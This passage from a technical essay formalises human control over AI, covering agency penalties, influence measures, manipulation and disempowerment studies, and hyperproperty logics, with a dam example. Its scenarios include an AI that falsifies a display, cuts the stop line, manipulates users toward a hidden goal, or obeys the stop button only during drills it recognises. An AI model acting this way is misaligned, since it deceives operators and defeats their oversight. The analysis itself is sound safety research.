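A specification can consider what a person will still be able to do, instead of measuring how far their mind has changed. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI which tries to satisfy people's intentions will tend to simplify those intentions, because predictable people are easier to satisfy. They also argue that people may not notice, because feeling in control is an unreliable guide to being in control.

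In this model, a person's agency is the sum of f(g) over the goals g still open to them, where f(g) reflects both how much the goal would contribute to long-term well-being and how able the person is to achieve it. The AI chooses the action that maximises the sum of the approval it expects from people and the agency that everyone affected will have afterwards. Whenever an action lowers a goal's value, the formula multiplies the remaining value by a penalty factor ζ.

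This approach avoids both problems with Harms's comparison. The AI can teach people or change their minds without closing off any goals, and it has a reason to protect them from a propagandist who would close some off.

But the penalty is badly designed, because the AI does better by making a goal unattainable than by partly reducing its value. Suppose ζ is −10. If a goal's value falls from 1 to 1/2, the goal contributes −10 × 1/2 = −5. If the AI makes the goal unattainable, its value falls to 0 and it contributes −10 × 0 = 0. A better formula would subtract a multiple of the value lost.

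A corrected formula would still miss much manipulation. An AI that persuades the operator never to press Stop leaves the button working, so the operator still has the option to halt the dam. Whether the measure detects a falsified display depends on what the modeller means by "able to achieve". In FALSE, the operator is physically able to keep the valley dry but doesn't know they need to act.

Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, and they want AI systems to take on more and more of the evaluation. They are right that a manipulated person is a poor judge of whether manipulation has occurred, but the AI suspected of it is hardly a better one. If an AI decides which goals promote well-being, it can leave out any goal it aims to remove. They also propose checking an AI's recommendations against basic human rights, which would at least give people a list that the AI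 didn't write.

### Influence and plasticity

Harms also saw promise in a suggestion that each instruction come with an allowance of influence. A request to learn about philosophy would permit about as much influence as philosophy lessons normally have. To enforce such an allowance, a verifier needs a way to measure influence.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, provide one based on *directed information*. For two sequences X and Y, each n steps long, it is:

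I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁), summed over steps i = 1 to n

Each term is the information that the history of X gives about the next element of Y, beyond what Y's own past gives. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity has a direction. The total mutual information between two sequences is the sum of the information flowing each way.

An agent's *plasticity* is the directed information from its observations to its actions, and its *empowerment* is the directed information from its actions to its observations. When two agents interact only with each other, each one's actions are the other's observations, so one agent's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, the more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, and the more her play can affect Bob's.

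An AI's empowerment over a person is therefore the same quantity as the person's plasticity towards the AI. If the AI can't influence a person, that person can't learn from it. Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period has an upper limit, so an agent with the greatest possible empowerment has no plasticity. An operator with that much influence over the AI would have to ignore all its warnings.

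A limit on influence alone can't distinguish informing someone from manipulating them. Suppose the dam develops a fault in half of all rounds, and a fault causes a flood unless the operator presses Stop. The AI controls the display, which looks normal if the AI does nothing. As before, the operator presses Stop only when the display shows a fault, and a safe run is worth 1, a halt 0 and a flood −100.

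| Display | Information reaching the operator's choice | Is the operator vigilant? | Rounds with the same choice as if the AI did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 1 bit | Yes | 50% |
| Always the opposite of the truth | 1 bit | No | 50% |
| Always normal | 0 bits | No | 100% |
| Always shows a fault | 0 bits | Yes | 0% |

A limit of half a bit would forbid the accurate display but allow the one that always looks normal, which the AI uses to deceive the operator in FALSE. A limit of 1 bit would allow all four. The modeller could instead measure potential influence by taking the maximum over everything the AI might display. That gives 1 bit in every row, because the operator reacts to the display the same way each time.

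The displays that never change score zero because nothing the agent observes could have been otherwise. Abel and colleagues show that, for the same reason, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity by their definition. They suggest that measuring the effect on an agent's beliefs or memory instead would help. But a lie can change someone's beliefs as much as the truth can, so a formula needs another variable, the actual condition of the dam, to tell the two apart.

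### How far AI moves people

Experiments with real people also suggest that the amount of influence is a poor sign of manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation by how it works. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, whereas rational persuasion uses facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and is open about its aims.

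Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their views on a public policy, divided money between two fictitious investment funds or chose between two fictitious food supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with the model for at least five exchanges, and the model had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, while in the other they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

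The table covers participants who began on the opposite side and gives the percentage who changed sides.

| Subject | Read cards | Model given only the goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8 per cent when they hadn't. Yet the difference in how many people changed sides was not statistically significant for either policy or finance. Appeals to fear or guilt even seemed to backfire, as they were associated with less change. Disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more change.

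The conversations also affected some decisions about money. About 60 per cent of the people who talked to either version about finance risked a bonus payment on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 per cent of those who read cards. In the policy studies, the model had no significant effect on donations.

The conversations were short, low-stakes and conducted in text, so they don't show what an AI could do to someone over several years. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what the conversation added, not the model's total influence. Both versions of the model hid their goal, so neither used rational persuasion as the researchers define it.

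Still, a limit on influence would probably restrict a lot of honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the amount of factual content in an AI's replies affected its persuasiveness more than personalisation or model size did.

The studies also show how hard it is to identify manipulation in a conversation. The language model that the researchers used to label tactics was 94.8 per cent accurate on clear examples, but only 57.3 per cent accurate on difficult ones. In a small test on difficult cases, experts agreed only slightly with the automated labels, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts agreed with ordinary people about as much as chance would produce. A modeller who adds a variable called "manipulative" therefore has no reliable way yet to set its value.

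### Writing "would endorse on reflection"

A common intuition is that influence is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For the dam, a modeller can write a simple version of this standard. Let Z be the dam's actual condition, Y what the display shows and H the operator's choice. The requirement is that, with probability 1,

H = H under do(Y = Z)

The operator must make the same choice they would have made with an accurate display. In the earlier example, only the accurate display passes. The choices match in every round with that display, in no round with the reversed one, and in half the rounds with each display that never changes. The condition excludes false alarms and one-in-a-thousand lies, both of which vigilance allows, and it needs no utility function.

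The condition needs a model of how the operator responds to the display. A modeller who doesn't want to assume one can require the condition to hold for every possible operator. The display then has to be accurate at all times, because any error would change some possible operator's choice. The requirement becomes AG(Y = Z), which doesn't depend on the operator's psychology. Engineers can help ensure it the same way they protect the stop line, by putting the sensor and display out of the AI's reach.

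This works because a single display can show everything the operator needs to know. In a conversation, an AI can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. To prevent this, the modeller would have to require the information to be complete as well as accurate, but nobody can read everything relevant to a public policy. Someone therefore has to decide what people need to know, and that is as political as deciding which variables to protect.

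For the chatbot, the equivalent condition is that users make the same request as they would under do(M = 0), where M indicates whether the chatbot manipulates them. This excludes both the chatbot that manipulates users and obeys them and the one that manipulates users and inverts their requests. But somebody must already have labelled one of the chatbot's moves as manipulation for the condition to apply.

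Changes in values are harder still, because there is no equivalent of Z to compare them with. The modeller would need to specify how long the person would reflect, which arguments they would hear and in what order. If someone tends to agree with the last argument they heard, changing the order could reverse the result, and nothing in the model determines which order is right. The result may also depend on whether the person reflects before or after the change. If a chatbot has made users love talking to it, they may sincerely endorse that change afterwards. They might have rejected it beforehand, but people might also reject in advance changes of mind that they would later be right to welcome.

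A more practical option is to ask people in advance which methods of influence they accept, rather than which conclusions they want to reach. An operator might allow the AI to show sensor readings, answer questions and warn them about propaganda, but not to flatter them or contact them at home. If the model records the method behind each message, the specification can require every message to use a permitted method. People can then still learn things that change their minds. This works only if they agreed to the list freely and someone can tell which method a message uses. At a dam the list can be short and easy to enforce, because the operator needs readings and alarms from the AI but doesn't need to be talked into or out of pressing Stop.

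## Choosing between conditions on states, histories and sets of histories

A verifier can check that the dam's display is accurate by inspecting one state at a time. To check that the operator makes the choice they would have made with an accurate display, it has to compare two histories, one of which may never happen. The kind of condition determines which tools can check it, how long the check takes, and whether anyone can monitor it once the system is running.

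### What a single state leaves out

Two histories of the dam end in the same state:

- NORMAL, NORMAL, HALTED: the operator pressed Stop.
- NORMAL, CUT, HALTED: the AI cut the stop line and then halted itself.

Every variable has the same value at the end of both, so a state predicate in the narrow sense must be true of both endings or false of both. Yet once the AI had cut the line, nobody could have stopped it until it chose to stop.

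The modeller can add a variable that records the past, such as a flag that turns on when the AI cuts the line and never turns off. HALTED and FLOODED then each split into one state with the flag on and another with it off, so the model grows from six states to eight. "The flag is off" is again a narrow state predicate. In larger models this takes a lot of computation, because a new variable with k values can multiply the number of states by k.

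A predicate in the wide sense can't distinguish the two endings either, because only HALTED can follow HALTED. But the requirement that a stop always work is also a predicate of this kind, and it detects the problem one step earlier, in CUT. The modeller needs extra variables only when the verdict depends on the past itself, as with the two towns that have identical dams, where only one town voted for the arrangement.

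Some facts about the past are hard to record, including who halted the dam's gates. Suppose that on a larger dam either the operator or the AI can halt the gates, and the AI does so a moment before the operator would have pressed Stop. The gates would have halted anyway, so by a simple test of what difference the AI made, it caused nothing. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that handles such cases by holding some facts as they actually were. If we remove the AI's move but hold fixed that the operator did not press Stop, the gates do not halt, so the AI caused the halt.

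*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) finds causes in a recorded history automatically, by examining similar histories in which the supposed cause is absent. There may be no most similar history. Suppose an operator checks a gauge every day forever, and we ask what would have happened if they had eventually stopped. The later they stop, the closer the history is to the real one, so no stopping day gives the closest history. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) gives a logic that can answer such questions even when there is no closest history. The rule that sets a variable such as halted_by can depend on comparing histories in this way, even though the variable may look like a plain record.

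### Slow erosion

Let m be some measure of what people can still do, such as the number of people who can run the dam without the AI. A rule that limits how much m may fall at each step does not limit the total loss over many steps, and tightening the rule only slows the loss. For example, if no step may reduce m by more than 5 per cent, an AI can reduce it by 2 per cent at every step without breaking the rule, and after 35 steps m will be at 49 per cent of its starting value.

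The table compares this rule with three others, for a measure that has been steady at 100 before the loss begins.

| Rule | When a loss of 2% per step breaks it | When a loss of 1% per step breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| No step may lose more than 5% | Never | Never |
| No ten steps may lose more than 10% | Step 6 | Never |
| m may not fall more than 10% below its starting value | Step 6 | Step 11 |
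| m may not fall below 50 | Step 35 | Step 69 |

A fixed floor is a condition on single states. The other rules compare different moments of the same history, so they are trace properties. If the modeller adds the starting value or the last ten values to the state, these rules also become conditions on single states of a larger model, and an ordinary invariant verifier can check them. All four rules are *safety* properties. A safety property rules out a bad event that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo (Clarkson and Schneider, *Hyperproperties*, 2009).

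The cumulative limit reacts early, but it also forbids lasting changes that people want, such as replacing half the operators with better instruments. Officials will therefore want to reset the starting value periodically. If they reset it at each annual review and the AI uses the full 10 per cent every year, people lose more than half of m in seven years.

A fixed floor allows no such drift, but someone has to decide where to put it, and recoverability offers a way to do that. Suppose the dam needs 100 trained people, and each of them can train one newcomer a year. With 50 left, they can get back to 100 in one year. With 13 left it takes three years, with one left it takes seven, and with nobody left it is impossible. Requiring only that people can recover *eventually* would allow the number to fall to one. Requiring that they can recover within a year amounts to a floor of 50, which rises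 if training becomes harder. If each newcomer takes two years to train, they cannot replace any loss within a year, so the floor becomes 100. Designers could combine such a floor with a cumulative limit that warns people well before they reach the floor.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described a slow, society-wide erosion of human control, which they called gradual disempowerment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Who's in Charge?*. Increasingly capable AI systems, they write, outcompete people for roles in the economy and culture, and people become less able to keep the economy and culture in line with human values as they become less central to both. This can happen without any AI seizing power, and each replacement can be small enough to stay within a limit on how much control people lose in a single step.

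A specification against this would need a quantity that people can measure in practice. Sharma and colleagues measured something narrower in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for three dangers: the AI distorting the user's beliefs, the user leaving moral judgements to the AI, and the user leaving it decisions or actions that ought to express the user's own values. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's.

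Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but both exceeded 1 in 10,000. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 per cent in those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found these in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

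Privacy restrictions limited the study to single conversations, which makes it weak evidence about erosion. If every user has three conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 could mean that each user has one severe conversation about every 14 months, or that one user in 1,300 has only severe conversations and the rest have none. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated episodes compound, because someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion. Testing this would require following the same people over time.

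A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, suggested that good advice might also slowly weaken people's habit of deciding for themselves, and that such conversations could be far more common than the severe ones. A grader who looks at one conversation at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. The effect would have many chances to occur, since Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reported in April 2026 that about 6 per cent of a sample of 1 million conversations sought personal guidance. But neither study shows that it does occur.

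Sharma and colleagues measure what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. By that standard, a town that forgets how to run its dam may have lost nothing as long as the AI serves it well. Approval ratings would be an even worse measure, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations also seemed to become more common among those rated between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

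### Why influence is not a trace property

Every rule for m evaluates one history at a time. Such a rule cannot express the requirement that people's choices make a difference, and an example of a machine with one button is enough to prove this.

As Clarkson and Schneider define it, a trace property is a set of allowed histories, and a system has the property if every history it can produce is in the set. Let the operator choose Stop or Wait once, after which the machine either halts or runs. There are four possible histories, and these machines produce two each:

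| Machine | After Stop | After Wait | Does the choice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Halts | Runs | Yes |
| Inverted | Runs | Halts | Yes |
| Always halts | Halts | Halts | No |
| Always runs | Runs | Runs | No |

No trace property holds for exactly those machines on which the operator's choice matters. Such a property would have to allow both histories of the obedient machine and both histories of the inverted one, which together are all four histories. It would then also hold for the always-halting machine, which ignores the operator.

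An engineer may reply that nobody wants an inverted switch. That is a good answer when people know what each control should do, because they can require it directly. "Whenever the operator presses Stop, the machine halts, and otherwise it runs" is a trace property, since each history obeys or breaks it independently of the others, and it rejects the other three machines in the table. Designers have to go beyond trace properties only if they want people's choices to matter without fixing in advance which choice should produce which result.

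Even the obedience condition misses some losses of control, however. If someone persuades the operator never to press the button, or removes it, the only remaining history is "Wait, then runs", which obeys the rule. In general, if a system has a trace property, so does any system that produces only some of its histories. A trace property can therefore forbid histories but can't require any particular one to be possible.

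For the same reason, recoverability in the sense of the CTL formula AG EF(control) is not a trace property. Suppose the stop line at one dam is dead, and a crew may repair it on any day or never come. Control is always recoverable there. A second dam has no crew, so its line stays dead. The second dam's only history is also a possible history of the first, so every trace property of the first dam holds at the second. But AG EF(control) is true only at the first. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point using the requirement that a program be able to terminate, though it need not always do so.

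Even the complete set of logs can fail to show whether control can always be regained. At another dam, the AI secretly decides on the first day whether the crew will ever be allowed in. The possible logs are the same as at the first dam: either the line stays dead forever or somebody mends it on some day. But if the AI has decided against the crew, control can't be regained, so AG EF(control) is false. Comparing histories can distinguish the two dams only if the modeller includes the AI's hidden decision in the recorded state.

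Engineers routinely remove histories, because an implementation usually does only some of what its specification permits. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs reveal nothing about the secret, but a version that always outputs the secret does only what the original was allowed to do. At the dam, a specification might let the controller answer a request for more water either by releasing it or by explaining why it won't. A supplier could deliver a controller that always explains why it won't. A proof that the controller obeys Stop would still hold, but a proof that people can influence the water level would not, so that property would need a new proof for the delivered system.

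### Comparing whole histories

A hyperproperty is a set of sets of histories. A system satisfies it if the set of all histories the system can produce is one of those sets. A hyperproperty can therefore require that two histories differ, or that some history exists. Making a logic for single histories more expressive doesn't let it state such requirements. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) notes that one extension of linear temporal logic, which describes single histories, can express every regular trace property but still can't compare histories.

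Computer security provided the standard example, *noninterference*. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer required that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Human control needs the opposite, since people's commands *should* affect what happens. HyperLTL, a logic that Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, can express both. It gives histories names such as π and π′, so that a formula can refer to several at once. Let o be the outcome, here whether the dam has halted, and let w be everything people don't choose, including the weather and the AI's moves. Noninterference then says that people's choices never matter:

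∀π ∀π′. G(w_π = w_π′) → G(o_π = o_π′)

In words, any two histories with the same weather and the same AI moves have the same outcome throughout. If this is false, people have some influence, but it can be very little. The AI that moves straight to CUT still counts as leaving people some influence, because the operator had one chance to press Stop, in the first step.

To require influence at every moment, the formula has to compare continuations of the history so far. HyperLTL puts all its "for every" and "there is" at the front, so Clarkson and colleagues also defined HyperCTL\*, which allows them anywhere:

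∀π. G(running_π → ∀π₁ ∃π₂. X(w_π₁ = w_π₂ and o_π₁ ≠ o_π₂))

Whenever the dam is running, every possible next step must have an alternative with the same weather and the same AI move but a different outcome. This is true in NORMAL, FAULT and FALSE because the operator can change a halt into a non-halt or the reverse. It is false in CUT because the operator's choice changes nothing once we fix the AI's move.

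The most important modelling decision is what to include in w. In the earlier example, the AI cuts the line but halts itself whenever the operator presses the button. If w includes the AI's moves, the operator has no influence in CUT, which agrees with the stop condition. If w includes only the weather, the AI's response to the button gives the operator influence, which agrees with obedience.

CTL also has "for all paths" and "for some path", but these don't help in general because, as Clarkson and colleagues explain, a CTL formula that introduces a second path can no longer refer to the first. For a single step, the modeller can get round this by listing the AI's moves and requiring, for each one, that both outcomes be possible. Over 30 steps with four moves each, there are about 10¹⁸ sequences to list, while the formula with two named histories stays short.

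Comparing histories can also limit the AI's discretion. Clarkson and colleagues formalise *observational determinism*, which requires a program's public outputs to depend only on its public inputs. If the public inputs are the weather and people's choices, and the public output is the water level, then the weather and people's choices must fully determine the level, leaving the AI no discretion over it. A dam whose water level never changes would also meet this condition, so it has to be combined with a requirement that people can influence the level.

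Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, treat explanation as another flow of information that people want. In their example, an applicant and a recruiter choose at the same time, and the applicant gets an offer if the choices match. In one version of the system, the applicant later sees what the recruiter wanted and so knows which application would have succeeded. In the other, the applicant never finds out. The applicant can guarantee the same outcomes in both versions. Likewise, an operator who learns after a flood that pressing Stop would have prevented it has an explanation but no more power than before.

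### Influence without foresight

The HyperCTL\* formula also has a weakness, because "there is another next step with the same AI move" lets people choose as if they already knew what the AI would do. In the example with two radio channels, one channel is always open, so the formula is true even though the operator can't tell which one the AI is jamming.

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *HyperATL*\*, give an example from security. A scheduler sends each secret number to one of two programs before seeing it. One program leaks odd numbers and the other leaks even ones. For any sequence of numbers, some schedule would have leaked nothing, so a well-known HyperLTL condition declares the system secure. No real scheduler could find that schedule in time. Their logic, HyperATL\*, replaces "there is a history" with "these players have a strategy", as in ATL, while still allowing comparisons between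 histories. Influence becomes:

∀π. G(running_π → ∀π₁. ⟨⟨people⟩⟩π₂. X(o_π₁ ≠ o_π₂))

For anything that might happen next, people have a strategy that makes something else happen, whatever the AI does. This formula no longer needs w, because the strategy has to work against every AI move. It is true in NORMAL, FAULT and FALSE, and false in CUT and for the jammed radio.

With only two outcomes and one step, this is equivalent to requiring in ATL both that the operator can force a halt and that the operator can prevent one, so a designer can keep the simpler logic. The extra power is useful for comparisons that ATL can't express. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) extends the logic further and gives the example of one group reaching a goal sooner than another. A designer might want to prove that the operators can halt the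 dam sooner than the AI can flood it.

HyperATL\* can also describe a complete loss of influence. Beutner and Finkbeiner's strategic version of noninterference, with the AI in the role of the system, requires the AI to be able to reproduce any possible sequence of outcomes, whatever people do. This holds from CUT, where the AI alone decides whether the dam runs, floods or halts. The condition is very strong, so proving that it *fails* would show only that there is some sequence of outcomes the AI can't guarantee by itself.

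### What the comparison costs

A verifier can often compare two histories by running two copies of the model side by side, a technique called *self-composition*. The condition on pairs of histories then becomes an ordinary condition on single histories of the doubled model. Clarkson and Schneider prove that k copies are enough for every *k-safety* hyperproperty, meaning one whose violations can always be shown with at most k finite histories. Noninterference and observational determinism need two copies. The slides *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA* point out that engineers can therefore use TLA+, a specification language already used in industry. But using two copies squares the number of states, so a model with a billion states becomes one with 10¹⁸.

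Influence isn't a k-safety property, because it requires another history to exist, and a finite list of histories can't show that none does. The computation needed to check a condition depends largely on how often its formula switches between "for every" and "there is".

| Condition | Example | Cost as the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| Holds in every state, with stored values if needed | m stays within 10% of its starting value | Proportional to the size of the enlarged model |
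| Compares every pair of histories | Noninterference | Very little memory; in effect, a search through pairs of states |
| For every history there is another | Influence | At least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| For every history, people have a strategy | Influence without foresight | Up to a double exponential for each use of "have a strategy" |

Clarkson and colleagues proved that a program can always decide whether a finite model satisfies a HyperCTL\* formula. Their first prototype checked models of up to about 10 states within 10 seconds, but could not handle 1,000 states. Later tools do better. Coenen and colleagues work with MCHyper, which uses self-composition to check hardware circuits. Beutner and Finkbeiner have built checkers for their strategic logics and tested them on small systems and benchmarks.

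Clarkson and colleagues show that no program can decide in every case whether any system could satisfy a given HyperCTL\* formula, so a verifier may not detect that a specification contradicts itself. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner prove that if the model is finite and the designer controls some of its transitions, a program can always find a controller that meets a HyperLTL specification or show that none exists. This problem is NP-complete for conditions on every pair of histories, and each further switch between "for every" and "there is" makes it harder. If the program has to design the whole system, the problem becomes undecidable as soon as the formula refers to two arbitrary histories.

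Designers therefore have good reason to use the simplest condition that works. A stop button needs only an ordinary condition on states, while erosion needs a floor or a cumulative limit with a stored baseline. The more demanding logics are worth considering when people want their choices to matter over many steps and nobody can list in advance what those choices should achieve.

### Monitoring a running system

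A monitor can raise the alarm as soon as m falls below the floor, but it can't do the same for influence, because a log doesn't record what would have happened after a different choice.

Clarkson and Schneider model the observer of a hyperproperty as someone who can reset the system at any time and start another run. This observer can refute noninterference by finding two runs with the same weather and AI moves but different outcomes, which proves that people's choices mattered at least once. Observation alone can never refute influence, because the choice might matter in the next run. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) studies monitors for conditions written in HyperLTL.

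Operators can't reset a real dam, and monthly drills are the nearest substitute. Each drill gives them a history in which someone presses the button, which they can compare with ordinary days. The comparison is less reliable the more the days differ in other ways, and an AI that recognises drills could obey the button only during them. A software agent is easier to study because engineers can save its state, run one copy with a stop request and another without, and compare the results. This works as long as the saved state includes everything the agent can affect. Engineers can't save and restore the state of a river, or of a town that has relied on the AI for ten years.
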